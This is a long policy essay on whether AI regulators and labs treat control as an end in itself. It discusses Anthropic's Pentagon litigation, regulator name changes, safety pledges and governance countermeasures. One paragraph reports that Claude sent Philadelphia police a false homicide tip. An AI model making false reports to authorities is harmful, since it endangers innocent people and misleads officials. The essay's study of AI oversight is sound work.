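Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over a $200 million contract that Anthropic had signed in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses" and said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national-security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

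When the talks failed, the government went much further than ending the contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarizes its actions on February 27 and March 3. Trump told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and forbade defence contractors to deal with it, even on non-military work. Judge Rita Lin observed of the government's written justification that the "record is slim."

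Lin had already suspended these measures on March 26. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her reasoning that if the government was worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the department free to do so. On August 27, she ruled that the measures were illegal. She wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable reason to believe the company would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

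The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law. A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25 (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the defence secretary's responsibilities included balancing the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

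These narrower restrictions plausibly serve their purpose. A commander who relies on Claude has good reason to worry that the supplier might object in the middle of an operation, and keeping Claude out of military systems removes that worry. The wider ban did nothing more for the commander. No operation depends on whether a company that sews uniforms uses Claude to answer customers' emails, and officials could easily have seen this. But if Lin is right that officials wanted to punish a critic, then their real purpose differed from their stated one, like that of the parents who kept a curfew because of their lodger, and the ban was not a case of goal displacement.

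Anthropic was seeking control too, over how an elected government used a product it had bought. Concern for safety and a wish to stay in charge would each explain this. Greed explains it less well, since the company risked a large contract and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Lin's March opinion, reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, describes Anthropic's position that Claude is "not ready for safe use" in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If readiness is the problem, the company should be able to name a test that Claude would have to pass before it dropped the limit on autonomous weapons. For mass surveillance, where a ban depends less on how well Claude works, Anthropic could accept a law from Congress in place of its own contract terms.

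### The case for government control

Attackers can use a powerful model the day it is released, while a hospital may need weeks to repair its systems. A government with a month's head start can test the model and warn the people most at risk. Its spies may also have told it which networks hostile states have already entered, information no lab can get. Commerce's controls took effect within hours, while a statute can take years. Conner himself accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action in June may have been legitimate.

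There are also good reasons for some secrecy. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which attacks the agency fears.

The argument over military use of AI is mostly about who should decide. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military "authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief" and his department. Americans can vote out a president but not Anthropic's directors. In April, the Washington court gave military needs great weight when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk during an active conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026).

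These arguments justify early testing, emergency powers and a classified threshold, but not hiding the framework's legal basis, the names of the companies in it, or how many models officials have delayed and for how long. Congress and the courts need those facts, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them. Conner proposes that Congress allow the executive to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The government could still have acted on June 12 under such a law, but it would have had to explain its reasons.

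### New names in Britain and the United States

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, not on bias or free speech. This change of priorities was lawful, and ministers announced it openly, so anyone who thought bias mattered more could object. The institute did not give up any control, because it had never had the power to stop a release. It kept testing models, and according to Anthropic it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

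The British institute exists to help governments understand the risks of AI, but their understanding is hard to measure. Counting its reports would be as misleading as counting inspections. A better check would be to ask ministries and labs, a year after a report, what they had done differently because of it. If the American framework stops labs from showing unreleased models to foreign governments, the institute could keep its staff and budget but lose much of its usefulness.

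The U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A year later, his department invoked national security to restrict Fable and Mythos.

Changing the name and mission was also open and lawful. It is more worrying that the centre has since lost its directors and stopped publishing its research. The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are dangerous, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, is only one of the officials consulted. American officials have therefore gained control over AI models while outsiders have lost much of their ability to see whether that control helps. This would make displacement much harder to detect, though it isn't displacement itself.

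### The EU's timetable

The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Its duties for general-purpose models followed that August, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation. These aims are so broad that almost any statistic could seem relevant to them. But the Act also requires the European Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028 and report on the whole Act by August 2029. Trump's order requires no comparable reviews. The EU reviews will be much more useful if they examine what happened to people than if they mainly count the documents companies sent to regulators.

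The Act is also a good test of whether a regulator will loosen a rule. It presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that number. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes computing power as a useful first screen, because officials can measure it before training, but a poor definition of risk. More efficient training methods can make a dangerous model possible below any fixed threshold.

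Harmless models will also begin to cross the threshold. If a training run large enough to reach it costs €50 million today and the price halves every two years, the same run will cost about €6 million in six years. By then a maker of school software might be filing the same risk reports as a frontier lab. If the Commission knew that most models above the threshold were harmless and still refused to move it, it would be treating the threshold as an end in itself. Moving it only when large companies complained would suggest regulatory capture.

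The Commission has already tried to loosen another part of the Act. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. That is a sensible reason for a delay, though companies had lobbied for one too. The proposal would reduce the Commission's control, at least for a time, which is the opposite of what an agency attached to its powers would do. If the Commission asks for another delay after the standards are finished, its stated reason will no longer explain its behaviour.

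### What companies gain from the rules they propose

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing before release. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, just as they needed money from investors (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people.

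Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's reply is stronger, because a pause costs money, whereas a company risks little by asking for a law while no legislature is likely to pass one. Anthropic could instead point to California's SB 53, which it supported and which passed.

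A rule can protect the public and also benefit the companies that asked for it. If independent testing costs $5 million per model, that is about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but a quarter of the annual revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million a year. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* warns that licensing could become a "competitive moat" around established firms. Exempting smaller developers whose models have no dangerous abilities would remove most of that advantage, so whether a lab supports such an exemption is some evidence of its motives.

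Companies also help write the standards by which governments judge them. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first one by Anthropic's account, so the scale would have supported Anthropic's position in the recent dispute.

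Anthropic also promised the government computing power for testing, help from its staff, and tests that officials could use on other companies. A poorly funded agency would find these offers hard to refuse, and could end up unable to check a lab without the lab's help. Anthropic says it wants the resulting rules written into strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A regulator with its own budget and computers would be better able to apply them.

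Most AI rules remain voluntary. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how Trump has endorsed a basic framework in which AI companies regulate themselves and potentially each other. The limits of this became clear in October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The White House then said it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm.

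The same article reports that Sam Altman has suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. The stake would recreate the conflict that Congress tried to end when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a safety delay that cut its value by 2 percent would cost the government $1 billion.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a bill already under discussion. He considered it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin complained that its wording seemed intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI systems, while setting an enormously high bar for the federal government to block them. That would leave Anthropic with more control over its own releases.

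Both features can be defended. A lab that has to satisfy fifty legislatures may spend more on lawyers without spending more on safety. Anthropic had also lost two models to a letter that gave no details, so it had good reason to want officials to meet some standard of evidence. But a high standard would protect a reckless lab as well as a careful one, and overriding state laws is in tension with the company's support for SB 53.

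In June Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process "grounded in technical facts". One way to check the draft against that statement is to suppose that government testers showed that a model gave amateurs real help in making a pathogen. Officials should then be able to stop its release within days. If the draft would not allow that, it protects Anthropic's control more than the public's safety.

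### The suit over calls for a slowdown

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

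Agreements between companies to hold back better products raise antitrust concerns because the companies can keep charging for the old ones. A pause would do little to protect the leading labs' position if it bound only the four companies, because smaller rivals could catch up. If it bound everyone, the leaders would keep their lead without spending anything to defend it. The labs might still be right that a pause is necessary, but someone else should then decide when it ends.

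Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Good guidance could let labs share methods for containing a dangerous model without letting them agree on release dates. If fear of lawsuits prevented that sharing, antitrust law would endanger the customers it is meant to protect.

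### Why it is too early for firm conclusions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers four months ago, and the American framework dates from about the same time. By contrast, the officials in Merton's essay had spent whole careers under the same rules, and the NRC had regulated reactors for fifty years before Congress told it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Most people in the new bodies can still remember why their rules exist, and few have had time to form a habit of defending pointless ones, though they may do so later.

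AI models have also grown more capable throughout this period, so these bodies have rarely had reason to give up a control. The clearest case of one doing so is the 18-day withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, which involved a company that was suing the government at the time. The legal position is also unsettled, because Anthropic was considering a further challenge to the September ruling and the government was likely to contest the August one. The EU's first required evaluation of its AI Office is due in 2028, and until then much of the evidence will come from companies and officials with an interest in the result.

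## Warning signs that control has become the end

Until official reviews of the AI regulators appear, outsiders can look at an organization's publications, its rules and what its staff tell them. We draw eight signs to check from bureaucracies, unions, charities and regulators. We expect each sign to be more common where control has become an end, but each also has an innocent explanation, so an observer needs to know what further evidence would show which explanation is right.

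### Controls accumulate

Fear of blame gives managers more reason to add rules than to remove them, so a buildup of controls can be a warning sign. Reviewers can look for it by counting the controls an organization has added and dropped over several years and checking whether it kept any after the danger had shrunk.

For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced construction safety staff and observed work on 11 building sites. They found that safety requirements were easy to add and hard to remove, though usually not because of bad faith. Many had begun as sensible answers to a real problem, and companies had few regular occasions to review them. A long list of rules may therefore reflect neglect, or a danger that has grown.

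Pointing out a particular rule to a manager can show whether control has become the end. One company required four departments to sign a work permit even when only one had relevant oversight. A manager who had never thought about this rule would probably drop some of the signatures or give a reason for keeping them.

### Success means activity

One warning sign is that an organization's announcements list inspections, projects or reports but never include an estimate of the harm prevented or the benefit delivered. Organizations count their activities because prevented harm is hard to count.

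In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its published safety goals: launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Its safety policy provides for a yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A project has to start before it can achieve anything, though, and Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. If Anthropic says in its next few announcements that the safeguards now catch more misuse because of the internal report, the report was a step towards safety, but we should be more suspicious if it only announces another report.

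### An organization loosens its own promises first

An organization can usually rewrite its own promises more easily than other people can escape its rules. An evaluator can check for this sign by listing the changes to the organization's promises and its rules over the same period.

A safety organization may be treating control as the end if it loosens its own commitments while holding customers, rivals or governments to rules as strict as before. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold. That finding shows only that they loosened their own commitments.

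Sometimes the promise itself was bad. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. Its promise to pause had a worse flaw. As GovAI points out, admitting that a model had become dangerous would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. The promise also had an escape clause from the start, which Anthropic broadened in 2024 to cover rivals that did not take equivalent precautions. GovAI concluded that it was better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep.

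If competition is the real obstacle to keeping the promise, Anthropic should restore it when that obstacle is gone. Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong one. Anthropic would judge for itself whether either condition had been met, but outsiders could compare its judgement with public tests of the models.

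### Critics become threats

Leaders who equate safety with their own control may treat critics as a danger to the public. The warning signs are that critics lose their jobs, their access or their right to speak, and that the organization attacks their motives instead of answering their arguments. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

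Some critics reveal secrets that would help an attacker, and an organization may be right to dismiss them. The next question is what happens to people who make the same criticism through approved channels. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Its board receives quarterly updates on these reports, but the public may never hear of them. Publishing the number of reports each year, and how many led to a change, would show outsiders whether the channel works without exposing anyone.

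### The same people set, interpret and waive the rules

When the people who write a rule also decide what it means and who is exempt, nobody else may be able to notice that the rule has stopped working. Governance documents often show who holds these powers.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy and decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also interprets the policy and is one of the people who receive reports of breaches. But the board must approve policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and both the board and the Trust must approve a risk report if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already impose. At OpenAI, leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without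 the executives' agreement.

The innocent explanation is that few people outside the labs have the expertise to judge such decisions. If so, the labs should welcome competent outsiders. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis had proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. These talks are only weak evidence that the sign is absent until such a body has rejected a model and the lab has accepted its decision.

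### Staff cannot say what a task is for

Merton expected officials' devotion to shift from a rule's purpose to its details. If that has happened, officials should struggle to explain what their work achieves, as the safety professionals whom Provan and colleagues followed often did. Journalists and inspectors can look for this sign by asking current or former staff who would be worse off if they stopped doing a task.

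But somebody else may know the purpose of a task when the person doing it does not. A nurse may not know why she records the batch number of a drug, although the pharmacy uses it to trace faulty batches. A task may also reassure clients or regulators, a use that Rae and Provan recognize.

You can tell whether control has become the end by finding out what happens to the results. One person told Raheemy and colleagues about receiving a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, and thought the reports kept coming because managers wanted the numbers. If nobody uses the reports, the people who write them have good reason to be vague about what the reports are for.

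### The case for more power survives every result

If a regulator treats a disaster as evidence that it needs more power, and a quiet year as evidence that its power is working, then no year's results can convince it that it has too much. An outsider can check for this pattern by comparing what the regulator asked for after good years with what it asked for after bad ones.

Both arguments can be correct. A town may have few fires because its fire brigade is good, and one large fire may still show that the brigade needs another engine. It helps to check whether, before adding new controls, anyone asked why the existing ones had failed. A field leader complained to Raheemy and colleagues that companies add procedures after an accident without asking why their many existing procedures didn't work.

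A better check is to ask in advance which result would lead the organization to want less control. An institute that tests whether AI models help people make biological weapons might say it would halve its testing of small models if 50 in a row proved harmless. If the institute can't think of any such result, its case for power probably doesn't depend on the tests.

### Nobody has said when the power would end

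People who take power to deal with a danger often don't say how they will give it up. An outsider can check whether the charter or the law names a date or event that ends their power, or a successor who will receive it.

The Future of Life Institute found that none of the labs' proposals for a pause in AI development defined what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Whoever managed such a pause would have power over everyone else's research. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each proposal depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms.

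Such conditions are hard to define years ahead, and a lab might try to stay just below a published threshold. Legislators could test this explanation by proposing a condition, such as that a public body take over release decisions once it has hired 200 qualified people and tested ten models. A lab willing to hand over these decisions might argue for 300 people or twenty models. If a lab called every version premature and offered none of its own, the difficulty of drafting would no longer be a convincing excuse. Under Anthropic's policy, third parties should ideally judge whether developers have made an adequate case for safety, but the policy doesn't specify when Anthropic would have to accept their judgement.

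### The signs in two organizations

The polio foundation had to decide what to do after its vaccine worked, and Anthropic has had to decide what to do as its models became more dangerous. Their records match the signs as follows:

| Sign | Polio foundation, 1955–65 | Anthropic, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls accumulate | Mixed: took a quarter of chapters' net campaign income from 1960, but gave up its arthritis program in 1964 | Mostly absent: released a model of the same class to the public two months after restricting Mythos |
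| Success means activity | Record silent | Partly present: counted launching projects and finishing a report as goals achieved |
| Own promises loosen first | Partly present: stopped paying for polio patients' care while taking more from chapters | Partly present: dropped its promise to pause and held the Pentagon to limits on Claude, but kept its existing safeguards |
| Critics become threats | Record silent | Mostly absent: Amodei answered a critic publicly and conceded some mistakes |
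| Same people run the rules | Record silent on who could overrule O'Connor | Partly present: two executives propose and apply the rules, but the board must approve changes |
| Staff cannot explain tasks | Record silent | Record silent |
| Case for power survives every result | Partly present: researched which purpose to adopt next, but apparently not whether to close | Record silent on what result would make it leave the frontier |
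| No end to the power | Record silent on any condition for closing | Present: the founders' majority ends if they leave, not if the danger passes |

The foundation changed its purpose openly, so it was a case of goal succession, but it still matches three signs at least in part. Anthropic matches four. The higher count doesn't make Anthropic the worse of the two, because the record lacks information on five signs for the foundation but only two for Anthropic, so Anthropic had more chances to match.

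### How much one sign shows

Suppose control has become an end in 300 of 1,000 safety organizations, and the other 700 are healthy. A certain sign appears in 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, or 240 and 350 organizations. Seeing the sign in an organization raises the probability that control has become its end from 30 percent to about 41 percent (240 out of 590), so most organizations that show the sign are healthy.

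Not finding the sign would be more informative. Only 60 of the 410 organizations without it have the problem, or about 15 percent. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how common the signs are, but any sign that half of all healthy organizations show will be weak evidence of the problem.

Checking the innocent explanation can help much more. Suppose a follow-up clears 280 of the 350 healthy organizations that showed the sign, and wrongly clears 30 of the 240 where control has become the end. Of the 280 organizations left, 210, or 75 percent, are real cases. Without a follow-up, it would take four such signs to raise the probability to 74 percent, and only if the signs were independent. They often won't be. For example, a founder who insists on deciding everything may produce three signs by writing the rules, pushing out critics and refusing to name a successor.

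### Hindsight, measurement and secrecy

Anyone who first picks an organization to suspect and then looks for signs will find some. If each of the eight signs occurred independently in half of all healthy organizations, 99.6 percent of them would show at least one sign, and 64 percent would show at least four. An observer should therefore decide what counts as a sign before looking, and apply the same list to organizations that nobody suspects. Even then, the list will probably fit the next scandal better than it should, because many of the signs come from cases that researchers chose after something had gone wrong.

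There seems to be no validated scale for goal displacement. Yang, Secchi and Homberg developed one for a related problem in *Measuring defensive routines*: the habits people in public organizations use to avoid embarrassment and threat. Their scale relies on individuals' perceptions, as does the work of Raheemy and colleagues, who don't claim to measure objectively whether a task makes anyone safer. To validate a scale for goal displacement, researchers would first need another way to tell which organizations had displaced their goals.

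The AI Safety Index gives labs numerical scores for their safety practices, so a lab could score well on a published framework that had become an end in itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the grades rely largely on public information and that several of the seven reviewers already had significant concerns about advanced AI.

Much of the best evidence is secret, such as who asked for an exception to a rule and what answer they got. Candid organizations can also look worse than secretive ones. The public knows about Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 only because the company disclosed it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, so an observer who treated missing answers as good news could rank all four above a company that had admitted a fault.

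## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Because much of the evidence is secret, outsiders may notice goal displacement late or not at all. Organizations and legislatures can instead try to prevent it, for example by making leaders easier to replace or by letting a power lapse unless someone justifies it. Researchers have tested few of these measures directly. Expiry dates for American state agencies have the longest record.

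### Leaders who can lose their jobs

An organized opposition has a reason to learn the budget and the rules, and to tell members what the leaders got wrong. Direct elections let members act on what they hear, and a small pay gap between leaders and members makes losing office easier to bear. The American printers' union had all three but eventually drifted towards oligarchy.

Electing leaders would work badly at a drug regulator, because staff would be choosing a leader for patients who had no vote. Training people to disagree is easier to copy than elections. Tolbert and Hiatt describe Osterman's study of a campaigning organization with an entrenched leadership. Its volunteers stayed deeply involved because their training encouraged them to discuss and dispute its policies. Such training can still fail if leaders listen to every objection and then do what they had already planned.

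Companies have tried to make executives more willing to leave by promising them money when they go. This can be expensive. In 2006 Pfizer gave its departing chief executive more than $200 million, although its shares had fallen nearly 37 percent in his five years. A safety organization could do it cheaply, for example by guaranteeing the head of a department two years' salary if she recommends closing it. That would help if officials resist change to protect their livelihoods, as Michels argued, but much less if they resist out of pride, as Merton argued.

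Job rotation spreads the knowledge that makes leaders hard to replace, and term limits remove leaders however much they know. There seems to be little evidence on term limits in safety organizations. Research on companies gives one reason to try them, which is that boards are less likely to dismiss chief executives who rose through the ranks and made allies along the way. But a chief inspector with a four-year term may spend the first year learning the job and then depend on deputies who have no term limit. If it takes eight years to understand a type of reactor thoroughly, rotating inspectors every three years would make people less safe.

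Outside recruits brought new habits to the Californian union locals that resumed organizing, and the parent union backed the recruits against reluctant colleagues. Whether such intervention helps depends on what the higher body wants. Officials above the American AI testing centre can also bring in new leaders, but that power did not prevent the centre's troubles in 2026.

### Separate jobs and two-sided mandates

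The United States in 1974 and Japan in 2012 moved nuclear safety regulation out of the bodies that promoted nuclear power, which removed one reason to overlook a danger. Companies can similarly bar the chief executive from chairing the board that judges their performance. Tolbert and Hiatt cite studies that link combining the two jobs to higher executive pay and more fraudulent financial reporting and white-collar crime. However, a domineering executive might both demand the two jobs and hide bad figures, so separating the jobs may prevent less fraud than these studies suggest.

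A mandate that includes benefits as well as harms, like the NRC's new one, is meant to make a separate regulator care about the harm of refusing too much. Soon after the NRC adopted the wording, the president ordered it to speed up, so nobody can separate the effect of the wording from that of the order. The wording probably did little by itself, because it didn't change what officials get blamed for. Publishing a yearly estimate of the harm from the agency's delays might do more. The industry would want a high figure, so someone with no stake in the result should calculate it.

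### Whether expiry dates lead to real reviews

A sunset clause ends an agency or a law on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Because inaction then removes a power instead of preserving it, the clause works against the gradual buildup of controls. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the procedure in Texas, where the date usually comes every 12 years. Staff write a report on whether the state still needs the agency, the commission, made up mostly of legislators, holds a public hearing, and then the legislature decides. Reviewers must ask how the agency could be "less burdensome or restrictive" and still protect the public.

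Most agencies survive. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted the results in 11 states, and McNeely (1994), in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, gives a national figure for the early years:

| Reviews | Number | Ended in abolition |
|---|---|---|
| All states, 1976–89 | Not given | About 13% |
| Eleven states, 2005–14 | 505 | 104 (21%) |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 (11%) |
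| Texas, 1977–2025 | 603 | 42 (7%) |

Ohio raises the average because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Texas also merged 54 agencies and programs.

The reviews may still be effective despite these low figures, since an agency that people still need ought to survive. Texas's record of changing the law is more informative. The state has passed 80 percent of the legal changes that its commission has recommended since 2001. In two recent sessions, it abolished 68 types of licences and permits, held by more than 100,000 people and businesses, in low-risk fields such as training guard dogs. An earlier review cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. In these cases the state kept a regulator but loosened its control. These figures come from the commission's account of its own work, but anyone can check whether a licence still exists.

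Conversely, abolishing an agency may leave its power intact. In 2025 Texas let its Lottery Commission lapse and gave the lottery to another department.

Legislators can also use a review to overrule an industry that benefits from regulation. A report in the Alaska Legislature's files describes how Florida stopped regulating trucking companies in 1980 after one of its most intensive reviews, despite vigorous lobbying by the Florida Trucking Association.

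Baugus and Bose think sunset reviews mainly shift power from the governor to the legislature, because an agency that needs legislators' votes has to consider what they want. This helps the public only if legislators care about the agency's purpose. Texas once let its dental board lapse because the board had not reached the compromise legislators wanted with another board, even though patients still needed protection from bad dentists.

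Reviews also take hundreds or thousands of staff hours. When the Texas insurance regulator came up for review in 1993, members of its board complained that their staff spent much of their time supplying the commission with information. Five states have repealed their sunset laws.

The public benefits of sunset laws are much less clear. A study by Waller, cited by Baugus and Bose, found no significant difference in spending between states with and without them. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* promotes a study by one of the institute's own researchers, which estimates that expiry dates for agencies raised economic output per head by 27 to 60 percent over time, an effect far too large to believe. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* more usefully recommends requiring a vote on every renewal and avoiding automatic extensions. None of these studies measured whether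 people were safer.

Expiry dates can increase control. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that laws with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. A government could therefore win an emergency power by promising that it will lapse, then keep renewing it.

### Conditions for tightening and loosening

Twelve years is a long time to wait for a review of an AI rule. A regulator can instead announce in advance which results would make it tighten its control and which would make it loosen it, so that some possible results would count against its case for power.

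For the regulator that reviews 100 AI systems, strict review became worthwhile when about 10 were harmful. The regulator could promise to switch to strict review at 12 and return to light review at 7. Between those numbers, it would keep whichever kind of review it was already using, so it wouldn't have to rewrite its rules whenever the estimate changed by one. With the same figures as before, keeping the wrong kind of review inside the gap loses at most about 27 points, when 8 systems are harmful and review is still strict.

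An outside body should decide when a condition has been met, because a lab that judges its own models against a threshold it wrote can make an honest mistake in its own favour. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The outside body should also decide when the conditions for loosening controls have been met, and it should ask for stronger evidence if a mistake would be irreversible.

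### Boards with the power to dismiss

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation can both dismiss directors, a power meant to keep executives replaceable. Tolbert and Hiatt conclude that boards of ordinary companies usually make only limited efforts to discipline management, even though directors have a legal duty to monitor it. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving five trustees such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

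A board that dismisses its chief executive needs someone ready to run the company the next morning, enough money to keep it going, and evidence it can show to employees. Otherwise it may have to take the chief executive back, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

A narrower power may be easier to use. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a single release without firing anyone, so employees would have less reason to revolt. The committee doesn't seem to have used this power publicly. That could mean the company's own safeguards have been good enough, or that the committee has been too timid. Ellen Aprill pointed out to Stokel-Walker that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed.

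### Who can enforce a public purpose

Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to make the directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit with its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to qualify. At the first day's closing price, 2 percent of the company was worth more than $32 billion. Few investors could afford that, but many pension funds and university endowments could buy $2 million of shares.

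A stockholder's suit would still be hard to win. The law protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved their decision. A judge would also find it hard to measure a decision against a purpose as broad as "the long-term benefit of humanity." A stockholder could equally sue directors for giving profit too little weight. A hospital harmed by an unsafe model could not sue under this law unless it owned enough shares.

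Attorneys general have done more so far. Because they supervise charities, those of California and Delaware could review OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. California's attorney general agreed not to object on certain conditions, including that the safety committee could halt releases. This put a safeguard in place before any harm had happened. Attorneys general have less power over Anthropic's structure because the company was never a charity. They are also politicians with limited staff, and they may lose interest once a restructuring is out of the news.

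Private citizens have had less success, as Musk's failed suit over OpenAI's mission showed.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators can check claims that previously only the lab could check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

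Anthropic's record so far is fairly encouraging. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Giving a public critic this access is some evidence that Anthropic wanted a real check.

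In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

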